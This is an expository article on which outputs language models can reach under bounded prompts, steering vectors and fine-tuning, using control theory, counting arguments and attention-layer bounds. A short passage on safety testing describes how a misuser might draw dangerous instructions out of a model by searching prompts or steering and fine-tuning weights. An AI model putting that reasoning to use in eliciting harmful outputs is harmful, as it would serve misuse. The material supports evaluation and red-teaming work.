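# Reachable Outputs of Language Models under Bounded Prompts, Activation Changes and Weight Changes

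## How prompts, activations and weights determine a model's output

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps to produce essays, code and conversation. The probabilities depend on the text and on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same from one use to the next. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes from the text and the weights to produce the probabilities.

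People can change a model's output by rewriting the prompt, overwriting activations while the network runs, or changing the weights. Any such deliberate change is an intervention, and the limit on its size is its budget, such as ten prompt tokens or a hundred training steps. Since 2023, researchers have used control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer machines and other systems, to ask which outputs an intervention can produce within its budget.

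### One sentence through a transformer

The standard design for a language model is the transformer. Take the text "So long and thanks for", which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use as a running example. A tokenizer first cuts it into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of words and word-pieces. Here there are five, one for each word. Each token has a number, and the number picks out one row of a large table. That row is the token's embedding, a vector that serves as the model's starting description of the token. In the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, which has 32 layers, the working vector at each position contains 4,096 numbers. (The model needs word order too. Some designs add a second vector for the position, others handle it inside attention.)

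From here on, each of the five positions has its own running vector, the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it to the vector. In the notation of *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), h_new = h_old + F(h_old), where F is the function the layer computes. After the last layer, the vector is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added. If someone adds another vector between two layers, it becomes part of this sum, and every later layer computes with it.

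Each layer has two main parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. At the position of "for", the layer multiplies the current vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of this query with each of the five keys, one from "for" and the rest from earlier positions. The dot product is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. The layer divides these scores by a constant and converts them into positive proportions that add up to 1. It then mixes the five positions' values in those proportions, multiplies the mix by another matrix and adds the result to the stream at "for". A layer runs many such computations in parallel, each with its own matrices. No position uses information from later positions.

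The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward layer), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. Attention is the only component that takes in information from other positions, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in an earlier draft of the same textbook. So each word of a prompt, such as "thanks", can affect what comes after a later word, such as "for", only through the keys and values it produces.

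After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a final matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Jurafsky and Martin work through the arithmetic with a four-word vocabulary.

| Next token | Logit | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
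|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "that" about 8% of the time. The temperature setting divides the logits before the softmax. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution, and at a temperature of 0.1, "all" has a probability of 0.95.

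Deployed chatbots mostly sample, because greedy text tends to be bland and repetitive, but much of the theory assumes greedy decoding. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) adopts it because it makes the system deterministic, so the same context always gives the same continuation. Greedy decoding also keeps the question from becoming trivial, since under sampling the model can already produce "that" with no intervention. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) observes that random sampling will in principle reach every token eventually, although the chance of any particular long passage shrinks towards zero. To make the model output "that" under greedy decoding, an intervention has to raise its logit by more than 1.7 relative to the logit of "all", and also past the logits of the other two words. This requirement is the same whether the intervention starts in the text, the activations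 or the weights.

Results based on greedy decoding don't fully match practice, because a product that samples may occasionally produce an output that greedy decoding never does.

### Where each intervention acts

A text prompt determines which tokens enter the model. It changes the context and the activations but not the weights. Text prompts include the user's message and the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. System prompts can be long. Jurafsky and Martin put the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1,700 words.

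A soft prompt enters the model one step later than a text prompt. It consists of trained vectors prepended to the input embeddings. These vectors can be any points in the embedding space, whereas a text prompt is limited to the tens of thousands of vectors in the embedding table. Prefix tuning trains key and value vectors and inserts them into the attention of every layer, as though earlier text had produced them. This is easy to implement because generation software already stores the keys and values of past tokens to avoid recomputing them, and the trained ones can be added to that store.

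A steering vector is a fixed vector that software adds to the residual stream's activations at a chosen layer during generation, multiplied by a number that sets the strength. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to make one without training, which is to average the model's activations over sentences in one style and contrast them with its activations on sentences in other styles.

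Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weight matrices. Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original matrix W fixed, adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, and trains only B and A. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-8 LoRA update to it, in which B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, trains 65,536. A steering vector for the same place has 4,096.

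How different are these methods really? Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, fit three of them into one formula. A linear step inside a transformer computes Wh + b, where h is the incoming activation and b is a fixed vector, the bias. With an intervention it computes

(W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb),

where ΔW and Δb are the changes and m₁ and m₂ their strengths. Fine-tuning can alter both W and b, LoRA alters W alone, and a steering vector alters b alone. Seen this way, a steering vector that stays on at every position is a weight change of a very restricted sort. It adds the same thing whatever the text is, whereas the LoRA term, BAh, varies with the activation that comes in. Prompts fall outside the formula: they leave W and b untouched and work entirely through h.

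Who can make these changes depends mostly on who runs the model.

| Intervention | What it changes | Who can normally make it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | Input tokens | Any user; the operator, through the system prompt | While the text remains in the context |
| Soft prompt | Vectors ahead of the input embeddings | Whoever runs the model | While the software keeps inserting it |
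| Prefix tuning | Keys and values in every layer | Whoever runs the model | While the software keeps inserting it |
| Steering vector | Residual stream at chosen layers | Whoever runs the model | While the software keeps adding it |
| LoRA | Selected weight matrices, by a low-rank addition | Whoever holds the weights, or a customer of a fine-tuning service | Every use with the addition loaded |
| Full fine-tuning | Potentially all weights | Whoever holds the weights, or a customer of a fine-tuning service | Every use of that copy of the model |

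For a model with downloadable weights, "whoever runs the model" can be anyone with suitable hardware. The last column describes the usual case, in which a user's prompt affects one conversation and a change to the weights affects all of them. But an operator can also apply the same system prompt or steering vector to every conversation for as long as they wish. With LoRA, an operator can merge the addition into the weights permanently or keep it separate and swap it out.

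### A heated room and a language model

In control theory, a room with an electric heater has a state, the room's temperature; an input, the heater's power; and an output, the thermometer reading. Say it is 0 °C outside, the room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the outdoors, and the heater supplies at most 2,000 watts. At full power, the room levels off at 20 °C, where the heat loss equals the supply.

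Someone who starts at 10 °C and has plenty of time can therefore bring the room to any temperature between those two limits, and that range is the reachable set. In only ten minutes, they can reach a much narrower band around 10 °C, and the band is different if the room starts at 5 °C. No way of turning the dial can bring the room to 22 °C without a bigger heater or better insulation.

Bhargava and colleagues apply the terms of control theory to language models. The state is the whole sequence of tokens so far, the input is the tokens that a user adds, and the output is what a readout rule extracts from the state, such as the latest token. The initial state is the text already in the context that the intervener doesn't control, such as another party's system prompt. The weights are part of the controlled system, so fine-tuning changes the system itself, as insulating the walls changes a heated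 room.

Engineers also distinguish open-loop control, where someone sets a heater's dial in advance and leaves it, from feedback control, where a thermostat adjusts the heater to the current temperature. Nosrati and colleagues classify prompting as open-loop control, which fits a prompt written all at once, and activation steering as state feedback. The second label fits less well, because a fixed steering vector is the same whatever state the model is in. By the usual definition, the LoRA term fits that label better because it depends on the current activation.

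Bhargava and colleagues list three ways in which a language model departs from the systems that classical control theory describes with differential equations.

**A language model's states are discrete when described as text.** Tokens can't be adjusted by arbitrarily small amounts the way a heater's power can. Anyone intervening through text therefore has to search through combinations of tokens, and a vocabulary of 30,000 gives about 6 × 10⁴⁴ prompts of ten tokens. *GenCtrl* (2026) draws the formal conclusion that the outputs text prompts can reach form a countable set, meaning they could be written out as a list, whereas a room's temperatures fill a continuous range. This discreteness comes from text more than from transformers. As *Taming AI Bots* notes, the same model has a continuous state if it is described by its embeddings before sampling, and soft prompts and steering vectors work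 with continuous quantities.

**A model's state grows with each token.** The initial text stays in that state when a prompt is added, so the prompt's keys and values share the attention with those of everything else in the context. The simple room's state is a single number, so yesterday's dial settings matter only through today's temperature.

**Each token comes either from the user or from the model.** The user and the model take turns adding tokens to a conversation, whereas a heater warms a room while the room is losing heat. After sending a prompt, the user has no further influence until the model finishes. If the user writes the desired words directly into the context, this doesn't show whether the model can be made to produce them, so Bhargava and colleagues exclude that case. Steering vectors, by contrast, act during the computation of every token the model generates.

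### The question

For a given model and starting text, we can compare three sets of outputs: those that some prompt of at most ten tokens can produce, those that some steering vector of limited length can produce, and those that some small update to the weights can produce. One question is whether any of these sets contains another, for example whether prompts can produce every output that steering can. Bhargava and colleagues prove a bound for prompts acting on a single attention layer, but Nosrati and colleagues find in a February 2026 survey of the field that activation steering still lacks a formal theory of reachability.

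A safety tester needs to know which outputs a model can reach because most testing consists of sending text and reading replies. If thousands of prompts fail to draw some dangerous instructions out of a model, the tester still has to judge whether an untried prompt would succeed, and whether the result would hold once somebody else can steer or fine-tune the model. A person planning misuse starts from the output they want and looks for the easiest way to get it, which may be a prompt or may require a copy of the weights. Because one working intervention is enough for misuse, the tester has to rule out every intervention within a set limit, and failing to find one that works does not rule them all out.

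## What a reachable set is and how large it can be

### Reachable outputs and controllability

For a fixed model, an initial state x₀ and a budget of k prompt tokens, the reachable output set R_k(x₀) contains every output that at least one prompt within the budget produces under greedy decoding. In Bhargava and colleagues' definition, the model reads the prompt, then x₀, and must produce the output immediately. Placing the prompt after x₀ fits the case where a user writes below someone else's system prompt, and it generally gives a different set. The set also depends on when the output is read. An answer that the model reaches only after a page of written reasoning is not an immediate output, but a readout rule that waits for the end of the page would include it.

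A bigger budget can only enlarge the set, because every prompt of at most five tokens is also a prompt of at most ten.

Controllability extends reachability from one initial state, the starting text, to all of them. Bhargava and colleagues call a model output controllable if every string of tokens, of any length, is reachable from every initial state. No real model can meet that standard, because a finite context window accepts finitely many prompts and each prompt gives one output, while there are infinitely many strings. Usable definitions require a model to reach only a smaller set of outputs. *GenCtrl* specifies a set of readout values, such as "toxic" and "non-toxic", and calls a system controllable on that set if it can reach all of them from every initial state. This definition works for any kind of intervention, including steering.

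Bhargava and colleagues also define k-ε controllability, which tolerates some failures. Given a dataset of pairs, each with an initial state and a target output, a model is k-ε controllable if the share of pairs whose target lies outside R_k(x₀) is at most ε. For example, if prompts of ten tokens or fewer can produce the target for 900 of 1,000 pairs, the model meets this definition with k = 10 and ε = 0.1. Harder targets would give the same model a larger ε, so ε means little without the dataset. All of these definitions allow a different prompt for each initial state.

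Only a theorem or an exhaustive search can show that an output is outside the set. An ordinary search may miss prompts that work, so if it finds prompts for 900 of 1,000 pairs, the true ε is at most 0.1.

*Taming AI Bots* came out a few months earlier and studies a narrower question. Its targets are "meaningful sentences", which it defines as anything one can build by cutting up, completing and joining pieces of text from the internet. They need not be true or even sensible, as long as a person could have posted them. The paper calls a sentence θ-reachable if the model generates it with probability at least θ. It calls a model controllable if, for each meaningful sentence, some starting input makes that sentence θ-reachable with θ close to 1. For chatbots, it also requires that a user be able to bring the last few tokens of the context to any desired value, whatever the initial context.

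The paper concludes that a well-trained chatbot is controllable in the space of meanings, where a meaning is a group of sentences that the model treats as equivalent. One supporting theorem shows that controllability requires the model's response function to be surjective, meaning that every possible response has some input that leads to it. Another shows that controllability follows if the function is a bijection, so that each user token leads to a different token from the model. No useful chatbot meets this second condition over tokens, since many different messages should get the same reply. The paper instead postulates that the map between meanings is effectively a bijection in a well-trained model, which assumes most of the conclusion. It concedes that testing even the weaker claims by exhaustive search is impossible in practice.

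Bhargava and colleagues object that leaving out meaningless sentences makes the results hard to use. They are right about inputs, because automated prompt searches often return strings of unrelated tokens that work very well. Leaving out meaningless outputs is more sensible, since few people care whether a model can produce a particular string of gibberish. The size limits below are mostly about such strings.

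### A model with one number inside

We can compare the three kinds of intervention in a toy model whose hidden state is a single number, h. The model accepts only three prompts, which set h to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. It outputs A if h is below 0.5, B if h is from 0.5 to 1, and C if h is above 1. Steering can increase h by at most 0.2. A weight change moves one of the thresholds.

| Intervention | Hidden states it can produce | Reachable outputs |
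|---|---|---|
| Any of the three prompts | 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 | A, B |
| Steering, with the prompt fixed at h = 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | A |
| Steering, with the prompt fixed at h = 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | A, B |
| Steering, with the prompt fixed at h = 0.9 | 0.9 to 1.1 | B, C |
| Any prompt, with the upper threshold lowered to 0.8 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 | A, C |

No prompt produces C, but steering can, for example by moving the activation from 0.9 to 1.1. Steering needs a budget of more than 0.1 to do this. Steering from 0.9 cannot produce A, which a prompt can produce. So with these budgets neither reachable set contains the other, even though there are infinitely many steering settings and only three prompts. Controlling both the prompt and the steering makes all three outputs reachable.

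Lowering the upper threshold lets text prompts produce C, but they can no longer produce B, because no prompt gives a state between 0.5 and 0.8. A weight change can therefore remove outputs from the set that prompts can reach, as well as add them.

### Unlikely, unfound and unreachable outputs

Suppose the toy model accepted 1,000 prompts, of which only one set h to 0.9. Someone trying prompts at random would see B about once in a thousand attempts, but B would still be reachable. Nor is a token unreachable because the model gives it a low probability after one text, since its probability after another text may be high. Bhargava and colleagues found short prompts that make some of the least likely tokens the most likely. *GenCtrl* fixes a way of sampling prompts and guarantees coverage only of outcomes that occur with at least a chosen probability p. An outcome missing from such an estimate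 may be unreachable, or the sampler may rarely draw the prompts that lead to it.

Finding a prompt can also be hard when one exists. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) study the problem of deciding whether any prompt up to a given length makes a given transformer produce given answers. The length limit can grow as a polynomial in the length of the answers. They prove that the problem is NP-complete, even with greedy decoding, one question and one answer. Checking a proposed prompt is easy because it only requires running the model. But a polynomial-time method for deciding whether a prompt exists would yield one for every problem in NP, and nobody knows whether such a method is possible.

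The proof turns a 3-SAT logic puzzle into a transformer that has a working prompt exactly when the puzzle has a solution. This shows that finding a working prompt is hard for some transformers, but it does not show whether trained language models are among them. A tester also can't rely on this result to stop an attacker, because the attacker needs only a search that works on one model for one output, and worst-case hardness does not rule that out.

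Reaching an output is also different from reaching an internal state. In the toy model, steering changes h from 0.4 to 0.6. No prompt gives 0.6, but the output is B, which a prompt can produce. A monitor that reads only text could not distinguish steering from prompting, but one that reads h could. Real activations have thousands of numbers where the toy has one, and whether prompts can reproduce steered activations is a separate question. *Taming AI Bots* uses "neural state" to mean the text in the context window, so its claims about steering a chatbot's state are not about activations.

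### Counting the outputs

With a vocabulary of V tokens there are V^k prompts of exactly k tokens. Greedy decoding turns each into one output, so they produce at most V^k different outputs, whatever the model's size or training. For V = 50,000 and k = 10 the limit is about 10⁴⁷. There are 50,000 times as many strings of 11 tokens, so ten-token prompts can reach at most one in 50,000 of them. For strings of 12 tokens the share is at most one in 2.5 billion. (Letting in shorter prompts raises the total by about 0.002%.)

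The argument places no limit on outputs of ten tokens or fewer, and it doesn't identify which longer strings are unreachable, so those could all be gibberish. It also doesn't show that a ten-token prompt is unlikely to produce a particular dangerous paragraph, because that paragraph is not a random string, and the model may already be likely to write it once the topic comes up.

Sampling raises the limit on the number of reachable outputs but doesn't remove it. The probabilities of all the outputs that can follow one prompt add up to 1, so at most 1/p of them can have a probability of p or more. If p is 1%, each prompt has at most 100 such outputs, and ten-token prompts cover at most one in 500 of the 11-token strings. Yu and colleagues express this in terms of loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so each prompt has at most e^α answers with a loss of α or less. They conclude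 that if prompts must stay shorter than a fixed fraction of the answer's length, every transformer has some answers it cannot reach once the answers are long enough. The length required depends on the vocabulary, the fraction and α, but not on the model.

If a string has a probability above 50%, each of its tokens must have a probability above 50% given the tokens before it, so greedy decoding would choose them all. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) points out that a string greedy decoding cannot reach therefore has at most a 50% chance under ordinary sampling. This is a weak guarantee against harmful text, because an output with a 40% chance might never appear in a greedy test but would turn up within a few tries in a deployed product that samples its outputs.

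Yu and colleagues also prove that if the prompt's length grows more slowly than the answer's, then for long enough answers no prompt changes the average loss per token by more than a small amount ε. But a small change in the average can greatly change the probability of the whole answer. Lowering the loss by 0.01 per token over 1,000 tokens multiplies that probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The loss at each token is also calculated given the earlier part of the answer, so once a prompt has produced an unusual opening, the rest of the answer may need little further influence from the prompt.

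### One prompt for many questions

An operator who writes a system prompt usually wants a policy, meaning a suitable answer to each of many questions, which is harder to get than a single answer. Suppose the toy model takes two questions, where the first leaves h unchanged and the second adds 0.3 to it. The three prompts then give the answer pairs (A, A), (A, B) and (B, C). The first question can get A or B and the second can get A, B or C, so six pairs would be possible if the two answers could be chosen independently, but three prompts can produce only three of them.

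The same counting applies to real models. With a vocabulary of V = 50,000 tokens, there are V¹⁰ ten-token prompts but V¹¹ possible combinations of one-token answers to 11 questions. Ten-token prompts can therefore produce at most one in 50,000 of the combinations, even if they can produce any single answer. Soft prompts have a similar limit. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) prove that, for any transformer, the number of questions whose answers a soft prompt can reliably set grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length divided by the length of a question-and-answer pair.

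Yu and colleagues prove that, for each transformer, once a prompt is long enough relative to the question and answer, the model gives that answer nearly the same probability for any two questions that have the same length and end in the same token. This happens because the question's share of attention shrinks as the prompt grows. The theorem doesn't give this length for any trained model. Chatbots with system prompts of more than a thousand words still answer different questions differently, so in practice the length must often be far greater than that.

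A policy that works on a test set may also fail elsewhere. Yu and colleagues bound the gap between a prompt's success rate on N sampled questions and its rate on the population they come from. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, their formula requires about 94,000 questions to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a gap of at most 0.1 for all prompts of up to ten tokens simultaneously. It requires so many because the guarantee must hold even for a prompt chosen because it did well on the sampled questions. For a single prompt chosen beforehand, a standard bound requires about 185 questions.

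### Budgets in bits

Measuring budgets in bits makes different interventions comparable. A budget of b bits allows 2^b different settings. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6, bits.

| Intervention | Choices | Ceiling in bits | Length of text prompt with the same ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | 10 tokens | 156 | 10 tokens |
| Steering vector, or one soft-prompt vector | 4,096 numbers of 16 bits | 65,536 | about 4,200 tokens |
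| Rank-8 LoRA on one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix | 65,536 numbers of 16 bits | 1,048,576 | about 67,000 tokens |

The last column shows why ranking the methods by their bits can be misleading. Many models accept prompts of 67,000 tokens, and prompts of that length allow as many settings as the LoRA does.

These figures are upper bounds because different settings often do the same thing. Doubling every number in LoRA's matrix B and halving every number in A leaves their product unchanged, and tiny changes to a vector may not change any output token. A limit on the vector's length also lowers the count by ruling out many of its 16-bit patterns. Settings that have different effects may still not produce the effects someone wants, as the toy model's steering shows.

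For soft prompts, the ceiling sets a maximum length of text. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) calculated this length by dividing the bits in a vector by the bits per token. A vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers holds 32,768 bits, enough to specify about 1,931 arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. They then measured how much of this capacity a model can use by training one vector per text, with the model's weights frozen, to make the model reproduce that text. They counted a length as within capacity if the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly when given the correct preceding ones.

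Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, reproduced 1,568 tokens of text from old books and 792 tokens of randomly chosen words from one vector. The two results are much closer in bits. The vector reduced the model's uncertainty by about 4,900 bits for the books and 4,500 for the random words, each roughly 7% of the 65,536-bit ceiling. Fan fiction published after the model's release gave almost the same result as the books, so the result wasn't just due to memorized training text. The smaller Pythia-160M could use only about 400 bits.

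The books come to about 3 bits per token because the model can predict much of ordinary prose on its own. At roughly that rate, the 156 bits in a ten-token prompt would be enough to single out one ordinary passage of about 50 tokens. The counting limit is therefore much looser for meaningful text than for arbitrary strings, but this doesn't show that every such passage has a ten-token prompt that produces it.

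Meyer and colleagues (2026) derive a similar ceiling from a model's limited precision. If each of a vector's d numbers lies between −r and r, and the model can't distinguish values closer than ε, then m vectors can produce at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) different strings. The maximum length at which every string could be reachable therefore grows in proportion to m. Beyond that length, each additional token divides the largest possible reachable share by the vocabulary size, V. To test this, they trained one to five vectors at a time on models from four families, using 20 target strings for each combination of vector count and target length. A trial succeeded only if greedy decoding reproduced the target exactly. In Qwen-2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, the success rate stayed high up to a certain target length and then fell sharply, and this length grew almost exactly linearly with the number of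 vectors.

The measured lengths were about 8 to 20 times shorter than the simplest version of the bound allows. They were still about 5 to 11 times shorter after the researchers corrected the bound for the shape of the region that the embeddings occupy and for the different amounts of space that tokens take up in it. This supports the linear growth, but it is weaker support for the idea that counting explains the sharp fall, because the fall comes at lengths where the bound would still allow every string. Either some other feature of the model sets the practical limit, or the search fails to find vectors that exist.

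Researchers usually measure the capacity of weights on random data. A model can't infer random tokens from general patterns, so every bit it saves in encoding them must come from memory. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained hundreds of transformers this way in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. The background review in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites this alongside an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for facts.

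*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) applies the method to interventions on a frozen model. It uses sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a list of 2,048, so each sequence carries exactly 704 bits, and measures how many fewer bits the trained model needs to encode them. The table gives the results for a model with 2.2 million parameters.

| What they trained | Trained numbers | Stored bits per trained number |
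|---|---|---|
| All weights | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all projections, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| Soft prompt of 190 vectors | 36,000 | 0.19 |

At equal size, the soft prompt stored a sixteenth as much as LoRA. The soft prompt's result comes from a single run and looks low compared with that of Kuratov and colleagues, who stored about 1.2 bits per number with Llama-3.1-8B. Part of the difference may be that their vector had to produce only one text, while this soft prompt had to work for 64 sequences at once. The models also differ greatly in size.

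Where LoRA is applied matters more in a larger model. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tan and colleagues measured 2.27 bits per number for LoRA on MLP layers and only 0.53 on attention layers. For the rank-8 LoRA in the first table, the full range of 0.53 to 3.40 bits per number would give between 35,000 and 220,000 usable bits. This extrapolates to a much bigger model, but even the low end is seven times what Kuratov and colleagues got from a single vector.

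The training method affects how much of this capacity is used. Tan and colleagues planted secrets in the training data for a simple task. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on the correct answers, stored 92% of the bits in two-digit secrets. Reinforcement learning with the same LoRA stored none, because it rewards only answers that the model produces, and the model rarely produced the secrets. The weight change that encodes the secrets was reachable, but reinforcement learning did not find it.

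Another of their tests suggests that the output layer can limit how much a LoRA stores. A rank-16 LoRA on a randomly initialized model stored 0.71 bits per number, because the output layer's scale was so small that no hidden state could give any token a probability above about 2%. Training one additional number, a factor that multiplies all the logits, raised this to 3.23 bits.

### Tokens that can never rank first

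The output layer can also prevent a particular token from ever having the highest logit on its own. A token's logit is the dot product of the final activation x with that token's output vector, which is one row of the final matrix. Suppose four tokens have the output vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, −1) and (0, 0). The fourth vector is the average of the other three, so for any x the fourth logit is the average of the other three logits and can't exceed the largest of them. If x is (2, 1), for instance, the logits are 2, 1, −3 and 0. The fourth token ties for the highest logit only when x is (0, 0), which makes all four logits 0.

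No prompt, soft prompt or steering vector can change this, since they all act by changing x. Fine-tuning that leaves the output layer unchanged, such as LoRA on attention layers, can't change it either. Sampling can still produce the token, but its probability in this example never exceeds 25%.

The rule applies to any token whose vector lies inside the convex hull of the others, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, credit the result to Demeter and colleagues (2020), who found signs of such tokens in small language models. Some output layers also add a fixed bias to each logit, which can let a token inside the hull rank first. In the example, a bias of 0.5 would put the fourth token first when x is near (0, 0) but not when x is large, so whether the token can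 rank first also depends on which activations the earlier layers can produce.

To see how often this happens, Grivas and colleagues wrote an exact test. For each token, it uses linear programming to find an activation that ranks the token first or prove that none exists. A faster approximate search handles the easy tokens beforehand. They found no blocked tokens in seven language models, including GPT-2 and BERT. Of 143 translation models, 13 had blocked tokens, and all 13 came from one collection with 512-dimensional activations. Nearly all the blocked tokens were single characters or encoding artifacts, and only two were recognizable word stems.

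Blocked tokens are probably so rare because activations have many dimensions. With random output vectors for 10,000 tokens, Grivas and colleagues expect no blocked tokens once the activations have more than about 30 dimensions, and current models have thousands. The models they tested are old, but the test needs only the output layer, so anyone can run it on a model with downloadable weights. Passing the test shows only that some activation would put the token first. The earlier layers may still be unable to produce that activation from any text.

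Changing the output layer lets the fourth token rank first. If its vector becomes (2, 1), then x = (1, 1) gives the logits 1, 1, −2 and 3. Each of the other three tokens can still rank first for some other x. The edit makes some new complete rankings reachable and others unreachable, but it doesn't increase their total number. Four tokens have 24 possible orders, and with two-dimensional activations and no bias, only 12 are reachable, both before and after the change.

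The same restriction applies to full-size models. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 4,096-dimensional activations, its logits lie in a 4,096-dimensional subspace of a 50,000-dimensional space. Most probability distributions over the next token are therefore unreachable with any prompt or steering vector, even if any token can be made the most likely.

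## What short text prompts can reach

For nearly every token in a large model's vocabulary, some final activation would make the output layer rank that token first. Whether a prompt of a few tokens can produce such an activation depends on all the earlier layers. Researchers have studied this by proving limits on how much a prompt can change the output of one attention layer, searching for prompts that produce a chosen output, and sampling random prompts to see which outputs appear.

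| Method | What a positive result proves | What a negative result proves |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem about one attention layer | Nothing, because passing the test is not enough | No prompt within the limits gives that exact output from that layer |
| Search for a prompt | The output is reachable, since a working prompt is in hand | Nothing about whether a prompt exists |
| Random sampling of prompts | Every output that turned up is reachable | A missing output is probably rare under the chosen way of sampling |

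### A limit on one attention layer

Bhargava and colleagues derive their limit from the way attention mixes tokens. Take one position in the initial state, with a prompt of k tokens in front. The layer's output there is a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors, in which each token's weight is e raised to the power of its query-key score. Let g be the total weight of the initial state's tokens, w the total weight of the prompt's tokens, and Y₀ the output the layer would give with no prompt. With the prompt, the output is

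Y = gY₀/(g + w) + S/(g + w),

where S is the weighted sum of the prompt tokens' value vectors. The first term comes from the initial state and the second from the prompt. The prompt does affect the first term, through the w in its denominator, but it can only shrink that term. It can't change its direction.

Both terms split into a part along the desired output vector, Y*, and a part at right angles to it, called the orthogonal part. For the layer's output Y to equal Y*, the two orthogonal parts must cancel, so they must be equally long and point in opposite directions. Since both terms have the same denominator, the orthogonal part of S must be exactly as long as g times the orthogonal part of Y₀.

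S can only be so long. If no prompt token has a vector longer than M_u, no value vector is longer than σ_vM_u, where σ_v is the largest factor by which the value matrix can stretch a vector (its largest singular value). The query and key matrices have stretch factors σ_q and σ_key, and the longest vector in the initial state has length M_x. No query-key score can then exceed α = σ_qσ_keyM_uM_x/√d_key, where d_key is the number of entries in a key. So k prompt tokens contribute at most ke^ασ_vM_u, and Y* is unreachable if

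length of the orthogonal part of Y₀ > kγ, where γ = e^ασ_vM_u/g.

Let g be 10, let each prompt token have a weight of at most 4, and let value vectors be at most 0.5 long. Then γ is 4 × 0.5/10 = 0.2. If the layer outputs (2, 1.5) without a prompt and the target is (3, 0), the orthogonal part is 1.5. Before the division by g + w, the initial state contributes 10 × 1.5 = 15 in the unwanted direction. Each prompt token can cancel at most 4 × 0.5 = 2 of this, so seven tokens can cancel at most 14 and eight can cancel at most 16. The theorem therefore rules out every prompt of seven tokens or fewer.

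In this example, no prompt reaches the target, whether it has eight tokens or any other number. Attention outputs a weighted average, and averaging (2, 1.5) with vectors of length at most 0.5 can't raise the first number to 3. The theorem's condition involves only the orthogonal part, so it can prove that a target is unreachable but not that it is reachable.

The limit kγ rises in proportion to the prompt's length, because a longer prompt both adds more of its own content and dilutes the rest. A larger g lowers the limit, since an initial state with more total weight is harder to outweigh. (A discussion in the paper's appendix has this the wrong way round, suggesting that a larger g may make targets easier to reach.)

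How much the theorem rules out in practice depends largely on e^α, which is calculated as if every prompt token got the highest score the matrices could give. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose when a few singular values are much larger than the rest. Raising α to 10 in the example would raise γ from 0.2 to about 1,100, and the theorem would no longer rule out even a one-token prompt. The paper doesn't calculate γ for a trained model, and its experiments don't use the theorem.

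### What the rest of the transformer changes

The theorem treats the initial state's vectors as constants, which is true only in the first layer. By the second layer, attention has added information from the prompt to the residual stream at those positions, so the vectors depend on the prompt and one can't simply apply the bound layer by layer. The theorem also leaves out the MLP and the residual connection, which adds a layer's result to the stream. Bhargava and colleagues describe the case of many layers as an open problem.

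The target is also stricter than what a tester would normally care about. The theorem concerns one exact vector at each position, but a token ranks first across a region of final activations, so ruling out one vector does not rule out the others in that region.

*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) shows that the residual connection makes a big difference to whether a network can produce every possible output vector from some input vectors. The paper's test is whether a network can do this for all weight settings except a set so small that training would almost never land in it. Attention alone fails this test because, with some ordinary weight settings, a token attends less and less to itself as its vector gets longer, so the second position's output can't be large while the first position's stays small.

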